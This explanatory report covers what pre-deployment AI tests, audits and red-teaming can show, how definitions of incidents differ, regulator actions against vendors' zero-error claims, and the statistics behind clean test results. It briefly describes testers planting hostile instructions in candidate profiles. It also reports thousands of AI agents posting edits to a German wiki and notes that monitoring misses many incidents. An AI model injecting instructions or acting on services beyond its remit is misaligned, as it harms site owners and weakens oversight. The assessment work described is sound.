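# Pre-deployment AI assessment and zero-incident guarantees: what can and cannot be promised about model safety in production

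## What does a pre-deployment assessment examine, and what would "zero incidents" mean?

A pre-deployment assessment is any examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system before its release to real users. Developers carry out many of these assessments; buyers, regulators and specialised testing firms carry out or commission others. The assessments test how often the system makes mistakes, whether people can trick it into harmful behaviour, and whether it meets some written standard. Vendors use the results to reassure customers. Sometimes they also promise, or a customer asks them to promise, that a system which passed its tests will cause no incidents once people use it, which is a stronger claim than the results support. How much such a promise means depends on what the assessment examined and what counts as an "incident", and people tend to leave both vague.

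### Models, systems and the ways of examining them

A model is the trained component. In a large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots, it is a neural network that takes in text and returns text. A system is the product built around the model. It usually adds fixed instructions, a database from which the software fetches relevant documents, filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes tools that let the model send e-mail or run code. A failure can start in any of these parts. If a product leaks one customer's file to another through the database, no test of the bare model will show it. A filter may also stop an answer that the bare model would have given. The testing firm AIDX Tech remarked that "AI model testing and AI application testing are different" in the lessons that the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body, gathered from a pilot programme of such tests.

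Benchmark testing mostly examines the model. Testers give it a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the answers by a fixed rule, which produces a number such as the share of correct answers or the share of harmful requests refused. The number makes models easy to compare, but it describes behaviour only on that set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people or other AI models play the attacker and vary their attempts to find ones that work. This produces a list of successful attacks, perhaps with a success rate for each. If a red team finds none, that shows only that this team found nothing with the time and access it had.

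Application testing examines the whole system in its intended job, using inputs like those users will send, and produces scores for each risk the testers chose to look at. In an outside audit, somebody other than the vendor checks the system, or the vendor's records and procedures, against criteria fixed in advance, then writes an opinion or issues a certificate. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes a definition of certification in which the independent body states only that the system met those criteria, so a certificate doesn't cover anything outside them.

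All of these can miss failures that nobody anticipated. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, evaluations and red-teaming look for anticipated failures in controlled settings, while real use also brings attacks, uses and behaviours that nobody foresaw. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, similarly told NTIA that pre-deployment assessments are not sufficient, because they may miss how a system behaves in the particular contexts where people end up using it.

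### One application test, and what it left out

In 2026 AIDX Tech tested a feature of JobStreet, an online job marketplace in the SEEK group, as part of a sandbox programme in Singapore. The feature, which appears on job listings, compares a candidate's profile with the job's requirements, then writes a short explanation of how well the two match, with advice on how to stand out. The software fetches the profile and the advertisement and gives both to an LLM, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation.

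The testers looked for invented or missing facts, harmful content (including leaks of personal data), attacks hidden in a candidate's profile, and bias on grounds unrelated to the job. An LLM wrote profiles of around thirty fictitious candidates for each of three sectors (office administration, information technology, and hospitality and tourism), and people checked them by hand. The testers used no real candidate's data. SEEK paired the profiles with public job advertisements from JobStreet's Singapore site, ran them through a test environment that copied production conditions, and sent the outputs back for scoring.

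To test for invented facts, AIDX used 100 candidate profiles and 900 reworded versions of them. It split each answer into separate claims and checked each against the input, awarding up to one point per claim. It also checked whether the answer stayed much the same when only the wording of the profile changed. The bias test used about 5,000 profiles in which otherwise identical candidates differed in a marker such as race, gender or the prestige of their university, so a change in the answer showed that the marker had affected it. To test resistance to attacks, the testers planted hostile instructions in the profile summary, using ten known methods. A second LLM did much of the judging, and people reviewed samples of its judgments. The work took AIDX forty working days and SEEK four.

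This test was fairly thorough by industry standards, which makes its gaps instructive. The bias test did not cover age, nationality, marital status or disability. The testers also left out the separate component that decides which candidates count as "validated" and therefore see the feature. They covered three sectors and one country's listings. They used a single candidate profile for each harmful prompt, so the scores give little indication of whether the same prompt would have worked with another profile. These gaps are not negligence, since the testers list cost among their main constraints. But a clean result would not have supported a claim by SEEK that the feature treats applicants without bias, because the test provided no evidence about how it treats a sixty-year-old, for example.

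One lesson the companies drew is that in many applications a crash or timeout blocks a bad answer by accident, and neither the user nor the developer can tell this apart from a deliberate refusal. A tester who scores the missing answer as safe will make an unreliable system look cautious.

### Failures, incidents and the risk that remains

Testers count failures, which are results that the test plan defines as wrong, such as one unsupported claim in a job-fit explanation. The failure rate is the probability that a single use (one request, conversation or task) ends in such a failure. Customers worry about incidents, which are events in production (use by real users after release) in which the system causes or contributes to harm under a stated definition.

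Many failures never become incidents. Suppose a model tells a job candidate that she has five years' experience with a program she has never opened, and she ignores the error and applies anyway. A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. An example would be the model telling her that she lacks a licence she actually holds, so that she is about to give up on applying until she rereads the advertisement.

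Even a low failure rate can produce many failures. If one use in 100,000 fails, a test of 5,000 independent cases has about a 95% chance of showing no failures, but a service with a million uses a day would have about ten failures a day.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Residual risk covers more than the failure rate measured in a test. For the job-matching feature, it includes the occasional invented qualification that gets past every filter, as well as any effect the feature has on older applicants, which nobody measured.

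### Two official definitions of an incident

The meaning of "zero incidents" depends on how an incident is defined, and official definitions differ. The OECD definition, which Perset and Aranda set out, covers an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident". Its *Article 73* requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in employment, education and critical infrastructure, to report every serious incident. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes. The draft also gives the Commission's interpretation of "serious", which the right-hand column below takes into account.

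| | OECD: "AI incident" | EU AI Act: "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Any injury or harm to health, psychological harm included | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Any disruption | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; in the draft guidance, only significant interference on a large scale |
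| Property and environment | Any harm, including financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation | Serious harm |
| Near misses | A separate category, "AI hazard" | Outside the definition |
| Misuse | Counts, even when deliberate | In the draft guidance, counts only if reasonably foreseeable |

Suppose now that the candidate with the licence believes the text, does not apply, and misses a better-paid job. She has suffered a financial loss to which an AI system contributed, so this is an incident under the OECD's definition. It is almost certainly not a serious incident under the AI Act. One person's lost opportunity is not large-scale interference with fundamental rights, and it is hard to see it as serious harm to property, which the draft guidance explains in terms of damaged goods and repair costs. If the same feature steered women away from engineering jobs across the whole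 site, the event would probably meet both definitions, since the draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender or ethnicity. However, the draft also uses a single wrongly refused loan to illustrate indirect causation, which is hard to reconcile with the large-scale requirement. The duty to report does not yet apply to such products, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the high-risk rules apply to employment.

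A real event from 2026 falls into the same gap. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools) that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German developers' wiki as a noticeboard. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a commentary on a training firm's site, Hennis (2026) doubts that the law required one, because nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' notes is far from serious harm to property. The edits arguably still did some harm to property, which is enough to meet the OECD's definition.

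The AI Incident Database, a public collection, uses an even wider definition that includes alleged harms and "near harm" events, so it would also count the candidate's near miss. From the same log, a vendor might truthfully report no serious incidents under the AI Act, three incidents under the OECD's definition and forty under the database's.

### Four meanings of "zero incidents"

Even with the definition settled, "zero incidents" can express at least four claims, and they need quite different evidence.

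The strongest meaning of "zero incidents" is that no incident will happen. This is a forecast about every future use, by every user, with every later version of the software. To support it, a vendor would have to show either that no input can lead to the harm or that the system has no means of causing it. The vendor can sometimes show the latter. For example, a feature that writes job-fit explanations can hardly black out a power grid, so a promise that it will cause no blackouts is sound but nearly useless. Testing cannot prove that the feature will never cause the harms its buyer cares about, such as misleading or unfair advice. A finite test without failures only gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which the statisticians' rule of three puts at about three divided by the number of independent tests.

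A vendor may instead mean that the testers saw no failures. This is a claim about the past, and a good record can fully establish it. The record must give the number of cases and their source, the definition of failure, the software version, and who or what judged the outputs. The judge often gets too little attention. If an LLM scored the outputs, "we saw none" means that the LLM flagged none and that people found none in the samples they reviewed.

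The third claim is that nobody has reported an incident since release. This may be the easiest claim to misread, although it sounds like the strongest evidence because it comes from production. An incident is reported only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with the AI system, and tells somebody else, who then decides that it meets the definition. The count stays at zero if any of these steps fails. The candidate who never applied, for example, cannot report the harm because she does not know that she lost anything.

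Automated monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Because the study covered cloud service incidents, the figure applies only loosely to harms of the OECD's kind, and it excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Public collections do not fill this gap because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, they include only incidents that the press reported or someone volunteered.

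Legal requirements to report serious AI incidents are limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records 27 provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report them, against 78 confirmed absences. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a penalty. The AI Act sets both, but its deadlines for high-risk systems (two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm) start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so no deadline applies to an incident the provider never notices. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

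An incident count can omit even a known event. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes a security incident, "RubyGems", that the EU's AI Office knew about although OpenAI had not formally reported it. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be. Reports can also come late. The agents' first edits to the German wiki date from 11 May 2026, and the Commission confirmed on 7 September, almost four months later, that it had a report. A record of zero incidents is therefore evidence only if the vendor can also give the number of uses, the period covered, the channels through which people could complain, and an estimate of the share of incidents that would have come to light.

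The last meaning is a contractual promise that the vendor will pay if an incident happens. This promise requires no evidence about the system. A vendor can make it honestly while expecting several incidents a year, as long as the price covers them. The buyer has to check the contract for the event that triggers payment, the exclusions and the cap, and judge whether the vendor could afford to pay.

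## Why do vendors offer guarantees, and why do buyers ask for them?

Some vendors make guarantee-style claims, which say that a failure will never or almost never happen without stating the limits of the evidence. The best-documented of these claims are the ones that an authority or a research team later challenged. They are not a fair sample of the market, because authorities and researchers rarely investigate modest claims. But these cases provide both the vendor's exact words and some evidence about the product, which is otherwise hard to find.

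### Three claims that authorities challenged

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims. According to the press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which used the product. The press release contains no alternative figure. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its rate and, as Healthcare Dive reported, paid no penalty.

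The company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That is the same one in 100,000 as the "severe" rate, so a hospital could not have learned from the numbers alone how "critical" differs from "severe". Pieces had recently said its software had written 5.4 million summaries. At one per 100,000, those would contain about 54 severe hallucinations.

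A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces picks summaries at random and has a second AI compare them with the medical record. The second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews and corrects the flagged ones. This is a reasonable way to catch errors but a weaker way to measure how often they occur, because the physician sees only what the second AI flags. If that AI misses half of the severe errors, the measured rate will be half the true rate, however many summaries the company samples. Demonstrating a rate this low also requires a sample of about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors.

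The settlement dealt with disclosure and did not establish the true rate either. According to *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, Pieces must either state what such a figure means and how it was calculated whenever it advertises one, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known limitations and risky uses. The terms run for five years, though Pieces can ask for release after one. The company complained to the HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the agreement, whose "sole focus", it said, was the hallucination rate.

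For about five years, until early 2024, IntelliVision's website advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". Its parent company builds the software into home security systems and touch panels that people unlock with their faces. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, objected in a complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. NIST's published results showed error rates that differed by sex and by region of birth, so evidence against the claim was public while the claim was still on the website.

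The FTC alleged that other advertising claims also lacked support. According to the FTC, IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and variants generated from them. It also said that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video, but it hadn't done enough testing to support such an absolute claim. The company settled, and the FTC finalized the order in January 2025. The order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing to support them.

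*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) considers what IntelliVision's claim of "zero bias" means. Some people use "bias" to mean unequal error rates, while others mean the developers' intentions or their care in avoiding artificial disparities. Ferguson declined to pick a definition, but he argued that because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One such interpretation is that the software makes false matches, and misses true ones, equally often for every group, which IntelliVision's software did not do. On this reasoning, a vendor that leaves its terms vague has more to prove, even though vague advertising is usually meant to leave it with less.

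Workado advertised its detector of AI-generated writing as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the developers of the underlying model had trained or tuned it to classify only academic text, while Workado's customers submitted other kinds of text, such as marketing copy (*Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment*, 2025). Testing put its accuracy on non-academic text at around 53 percent, and an FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The consent order became final in August 2025.

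A detector could in principle score 98 percent on essays and 53 percent on advertisements, and both figures would be correct. According to the FTC, Workado's claim was misleading because the company applied the 98 percent figure to all types of text. IntelliVision and Workado both settled, so no court has tested the FTC's allegations against them.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

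Lawyers have a reason to want a tool that never invents anything. Since 2023, judges have penalised lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Lawyers can avoid this by checking every citation, but that takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. A vendor that promises no hallucinations is in effect telling lawyers they can skip the check.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) quotes several vendors that made this offer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database. All three were describing retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind the Singapore job-matching feature.

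The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later drop questions that did not support their conclusions. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise to test whether the tool would correct it. People judged the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it.

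The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal products. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used for comparison.

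Whether LexisNexis's claim was false depends on how one reads "linked legal citations". When somebody asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case with a real citation, but another judge had decided it. The link leads to a real document, so the citation is free of hallucination in the narrow sense, but the answer is still wrong. Magesh and colleagues point out that by this standard a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and never hallucinate. They also argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer who clicks the link will find something there. LexisNexis later said that its promise was "not perfection", only that linked citations would be hallucination-free. This was a more honest description, but a busy lawyer might well miss the difference.

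The Stanford rates don't show how often the tools went wrong in everyday practice, because some of the questions were deliberately hard. The products also date from the first half of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. But a single hallucination disproves the claim that a tool does not hallucinate at all, so the exact rate hardly matters for judging that claim.

A newer test gives better results, although it covers different products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) evaluated answers collected in July 2025 to about 200 research questions from law firms. Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four beat a group of practising lawyers who worked without generative AI. This improvement may well justify buying such a tool, but accuracy about twenty points short of perfect does not support the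 word "free". The test also leaves out the largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which did not opt in, and another vendor, vLex, which withdrew, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

Thomson Reuters has built a benchmark of hundreds of attorney-written tasks to measure whether a system can complete legal work to a "fiduciary-grade standard" (Thomson Reuters, 2026). *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), written by an executive at the company, reports that experienced attorneys reviewed the company's product, CoCounsel Legal, on fifty of these tasks. The tasks are probably closer to real legal work than short questions are, but the vendor chose them, set the standard and sells the product, so a buyer cannot treat the result as independent.

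Errors still reach the courts. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* recounts that in *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer had his staff draft appeal briefs with CoCounsel and filed them without properly checking the citations. The AI Incident Database lists false quotations and misleading descriptions of precedent in the briefs. In April 2026 the appeals court penalized the lawyer but not the vendor. It removed him from the case and denied him payment, and his client had to start the appeal again with a new lawyer.

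*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker counts court matters of every kind, so the total is weak evidence about the specialist products. Automated checking has not solved the problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working in several steps with tools, caught 84.4% and missed roughly one in six.

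### What a seller in the United States must be able to prove

US advertising law lets a company make a bold claim about an AI product if it already has evidence for the claim. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation. The FTC doesn't have to prove the claim false, so a vendor that guesses its error rate and advertises the guess has broken the rule even if the guess turns out to be right.

It is less clear how much evidence is enough. The Workado order requires evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" to support the claim, a standard that doesn't specify how many test cases are needed or who should run them. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note, says that standards for AI performance claims are still developing and are likely to require information about how the developer trained and tested the model. However,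 no amount of testing will substantiate an unqualified claim of zero incidents.

The FTC's approach to AI has changed since these cases began, but its treatment of advertising has changed less than one might expect. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its earlier orders and, where appropriate, seek to modify or set aside any that unduly burden innovation. In December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could have been used to produce fake reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a lawyer's account from August, says the agency has pulled back from cases about what an AI tool might enable but still pursues companies that misdescribe what their products do. The Workado order became final after the Action Plan, and Ferguson, who wrote the opinion on "zero bias", now chairs the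 agency.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies directly to guarantees. As DiResta summarises it, a wrong output does not by itself break the law, but a company may be deceiving consumers if it misrepresents how likely wrong outputs are. A vendor whose chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong can therefore disclose that rate and sell the chatbot, but it takes a legal risk if it advertises the chatbot as error-free.

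The immediate penalties can be mild, however. Pieces paid nothing, and the Workado order as proposed contained no fine for the original claim, though each later violation may carry a penalty of up to $53,088. The FTC has sought much larger sums over promises about money. It obtained an $18 million judgment in a proposed order against Air AI, which it accused of misleading small businesses about likely earnings and refund guarantees. A company that only overstates its product's accuracy may reasonably expect a lighter penalty.

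### What a promise does for the buyer and the seller

Assessment firms word their promises more carefully than the vendors above. Armilla, which assesses AI products and arranges insurance for them, sells a warranty called "Armilla Guaranteed". The AI vendor commits in writing that its system will meet agreed metrics, such as a level of accuracy, and the warranty pays compensation if it does not. Neither Armilla nor any of the vendors above promised "zero incidents" in those words. IntelliVision's "zero" and LexisNexis's "100%" come closest, but each is about a single property of the output, not about harm.

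Buyers ask for guarantees because they usually cannot judge the product themselves. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI and the testing firm Resaro, describes a typical purchase in which the buyer has seen a demonstration, a benchmark report and the vendor's own claims, but cannot independently check whether the system does its job well. Car buyers can look up crash-test ratings and stopping distances, and a dealer who refused to provide them would lose the sale, whereas an AI vendor can refuse such evidence without losing business. Resaro sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way, but the legal research market fits the description. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access from the Stanford team and granted it only after the first results came out.

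Since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, economists have studied markets in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. These buyers will pay only an average price, which is too little for the sellers of good products. A good seller can signal its quality by offering something a bad seller cannot afford to offer, such as a warranty. Suppose one vendor's system fails once in 10,000 uses and another's once in 100, and both promise $500 for each failure. The promise costs the first vendor five cents a use on average and the second five dollars. If the service sells for a dollar a use, only the first vendor can keep the promise and stay in business, so the offer gives a buyer some evidence of reliability before any testing.

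Putting the phrase "hallucination-free" on a website costs any vendor nothing unless a customer or regulator later makes them pay for it, so a buyer should learn very little from it. Buyers still seem to respond to such wording, or vendors would not bother with it. Partnership on AI and Resaro suggest this is partly because many organisations don't realise how little they know and are in a hurry because they fear falling behind competitors.

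Vendors say that guarantees help them sell. Armilla advertises that its warranty will "shorten sales cycles". On the same page, the chief executive of Private AI, which makes software that removes personal details from data, calls the outside verification and warranty "a powerful asset in sales cycles" that speeds up discussions with large companies. Armilla and Private AI both chose to mention this benefit, which is fairly good evidence that it is why vendors buy the product, although a testimonial on a seller's website is weak evidence of how much time anybody saved.

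Another testimonial there comes from Accend, which sells AI-based risk assessment. A large financial technology company had asked bidders for an independent audit on a tight timeline, and Accend hired Armilla to supply it. Buyers have reason to make such requests, because a procurement officer who chooses a system will probably have to explain the choice if the system fails. An audit report or written guarantee helps the officer defend the choice, whether or not it made the failure less likely. The officer rarely has to explain why a more cautious vendor lost. A bidder that reports "no more than three failures per thousand on these tasks" gives far more information than one that writes "hallucination-free", but may score lower.

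Competition then pushes other vendors to make similar claims. The legal research advertisements compared products with their competitors. LexisNexis began its 100% claim with "unlike other vendors", and Casetext compared itself with the most advanced language models. Once one company has claimed zero errors, a rival that publishes an honest error rate appears to be admitting to a defect. The rival could explain that every vendor's tools make mistakes, but that is awkward to say in a sales meeting and hard for the customer to check.

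### Who pays the assessor

An outside assessment sometimes breaks this cycle, but the vendor often chooses and pays the assessor, which then depends on the companies it judges for future work. Accend hired its own auditor, and under the Texas agreement Pieces would hire its own too. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant in its legal study is a customer, and it lets any vendor withdraw before publication. It took sensible precautions, such as hiding the products' identities from the people who scored the answers. But careful scoring cannot correct for the vendors that withdrew, and a vendor that expects a poor score has the most reason to withdraw.

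The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and those auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the plants then polluted less.

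No comparable experiment with AI assessors is publicly known. The comparison is also imperfect, because an auditor in Gujarat measured a known pollutant against a fixed limit, whereas an AI assessor also helps decide what to measure. This probably makes it easier to produce a favorable result, since an assessor can please a client by leaving out a difficult test, without falsifying anything. An insurer that must pay when the product fails has some reason to object to such omissions.

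### Zero as a goal

Other industries used slogans and targets of zero long before anyone applied them to AI. American missile manufacturers ran "zero defects" campaigns in the 1960s. Construction, mining and oil companies later adopted "zero harm" or "zero accidents" as a slogan and sometimes as a formal target. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy that aims to eventually eliminate deaths and serious injuries on the country's roads. A buyer who has spent years in one of these industries may ask an AI vendor for zero incidents without meaning it as a statistical claim.

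Defenders of zero-incident targets argue, with good reason, that a construction firm with a target of two deaths a year is telling its workers that two deaths would be a success. They see zero as a goal to work toward, so every accident needs an explanation, even in a year when the total is low.

Vision Zero treats zero as a practical goal for engineers, without promising any particular driver a safe journey. Its designers assume that drivers will keep making mistakes, and they ask road builders to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. For example, a cable barrier down the middle of a road doesn't stop a tired driver from drifting out of the lane, but it does prevent a head-on collision.

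Annual road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to about 200 to 230 in the early 2020s. Over roughly the same period, they also fell by more than half in Great Britain, which set no national goal of zero. Better cars and emergency care helped in both countries, so the Swedish figures alone cannot show how much the goal contributed. They do show that a policy can be worth keeping even when a country falls well short of zero for 25 years.

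When managers turn the goal of zero injuries into a count and reward people for keeping it at zero, people can prevent injuries or hide them, and hiding them is often easier. A 2008 study by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors at a large American construction site with medical claims from the site's insurance programme, which covered the same workers. The logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers a year and omitted a further 10.90 per 100 that should have been recorded. Contractors whose workers described a poor attitude to safety left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, compared with 47% for those whose workers described a good one. A low count may therefore mean little, even at firms with a good attitude to safety. The study cannot show that zero targets cause under-reporting, because it did not compare firms with and without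 them.

An accurate count can also mislead. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day of work. That evening the rig exploded, killing eleven people. The safety record reflected the risk of falls and crushed fingers but gave almost no information about the risk of a blowout.

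In a 2017 paper, *UK construction safety: a zero paradox?*, Sherratt and Dainty compared fatal and serious accidents at large British contractors with and without a zero policy. Deaths and life-changing injuries are a better test than minor injuries because they are difficult to conceal. Workers under a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury.

This evidence is only suggestive. Firms chose their own policies, and those that chose zero may take on more dangerous projects or may have adopted the policy because their safety record was already bad. British construction records only tens of deaths a year, so a few accidents can change the comparison between two groups of firms. A written policy is also a poor guide to what happens on a particular site. The study is not good evidence that zero policies cause deaths, but if they made sites much safer, we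 would expect some sign of it in the figures, and there was none.

An AI company can treat zero incidents as a design goal, as Sweden's road builders do, and look for designs in which a model's mistake does no damage, such as requiring a person to approve every payment. Or it can pay a bonus to the team that reports no incidents, but the team will soon learn how much the bonus depends on what counts as an incident. A company can honestly adopt zero as a goal even on a day when its product fails a hundred times. But if it promises zero incidents in a contract or an advertisement, the buyer is entitled to ask for evidence.

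## What does a test with no failures prove?

A vendor who has to support a guarantee usually cites a test with no failures. That test covered a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but the buyer wants to know about the next million. Some short algebra relates the test result to those future cases.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, independently of every other use. One test then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n tests all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

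(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate (the highest rate still compatible with the results at that confidence) is about 3/n.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of this length would finish without a failure less than one time in twenty. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/n.

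If a customer-service chatbot gets through 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At a million conversations a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures a month. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but nobody can tell from this test whether the chatbot will fail 900 times next month or never. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn measured failure rates into expected failures. It calls the result a first-order approximation, which doesn't account for users who adapt or attack.

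The rule also gives the number of clean tests needed to support a claim. A claim of at most one failure in 100,000, the rate Pieces advertised for its hospital summaries, needs about 300,000. A system that fails at exactly that rate meets the claim but has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure. To have an even chance, it would have to fail only about once in 430,000 uses. A developer can instead plan a longer test that allows one failure, since one failure in about 474,000 tests supports the same claim as none in 300,000.

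### When the rule holds

That derivation depends on the conversations being independent, but testers rarely write 3,000 unrelated conversations. They might write 120 scenarios and have a model reword each one to make 25 versions. If the chatbot handles one version properly, it will probably handle the other 24 properly too, so those add less information than 24 new scenarios would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ measures how similar results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of the security-testing firm APIsec, applies this correction to AI tests. With 25 versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the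 design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 conversations then count as about 880 independent ones, the bound rises to 0.34%, and the chatbot could fail 3,400 times a month.

The Singapore test of the job-matching feature used 100 candidate profiles and 900 rewordings of them. With ρ at 0.1, those 1,000 cases provide as much evidence as about 530 independent ones. If rewording made no difference to the results, they provide only as much as 100.

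Kaur warns that the effective sample size is an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly. A test with no failures provides no information about how failures cluster, so the tester has to get ρ from another source, such as the failures of an earlier version.

Sampling several responses to each prompt may still not show how often a model's responses fail. For the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. As Kaur points out, this gives a failure rate per prompt, whereas a user receives a single response. Outsiders can't calculate the rate per response because the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Repeated sampling can also miss rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling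 in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe answer that appears once in a million responses, which testers who draw ten responses per prompt will almost certainly miss.

The count is even lower for a human red-teamer. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial would require another expert to start from scratch.

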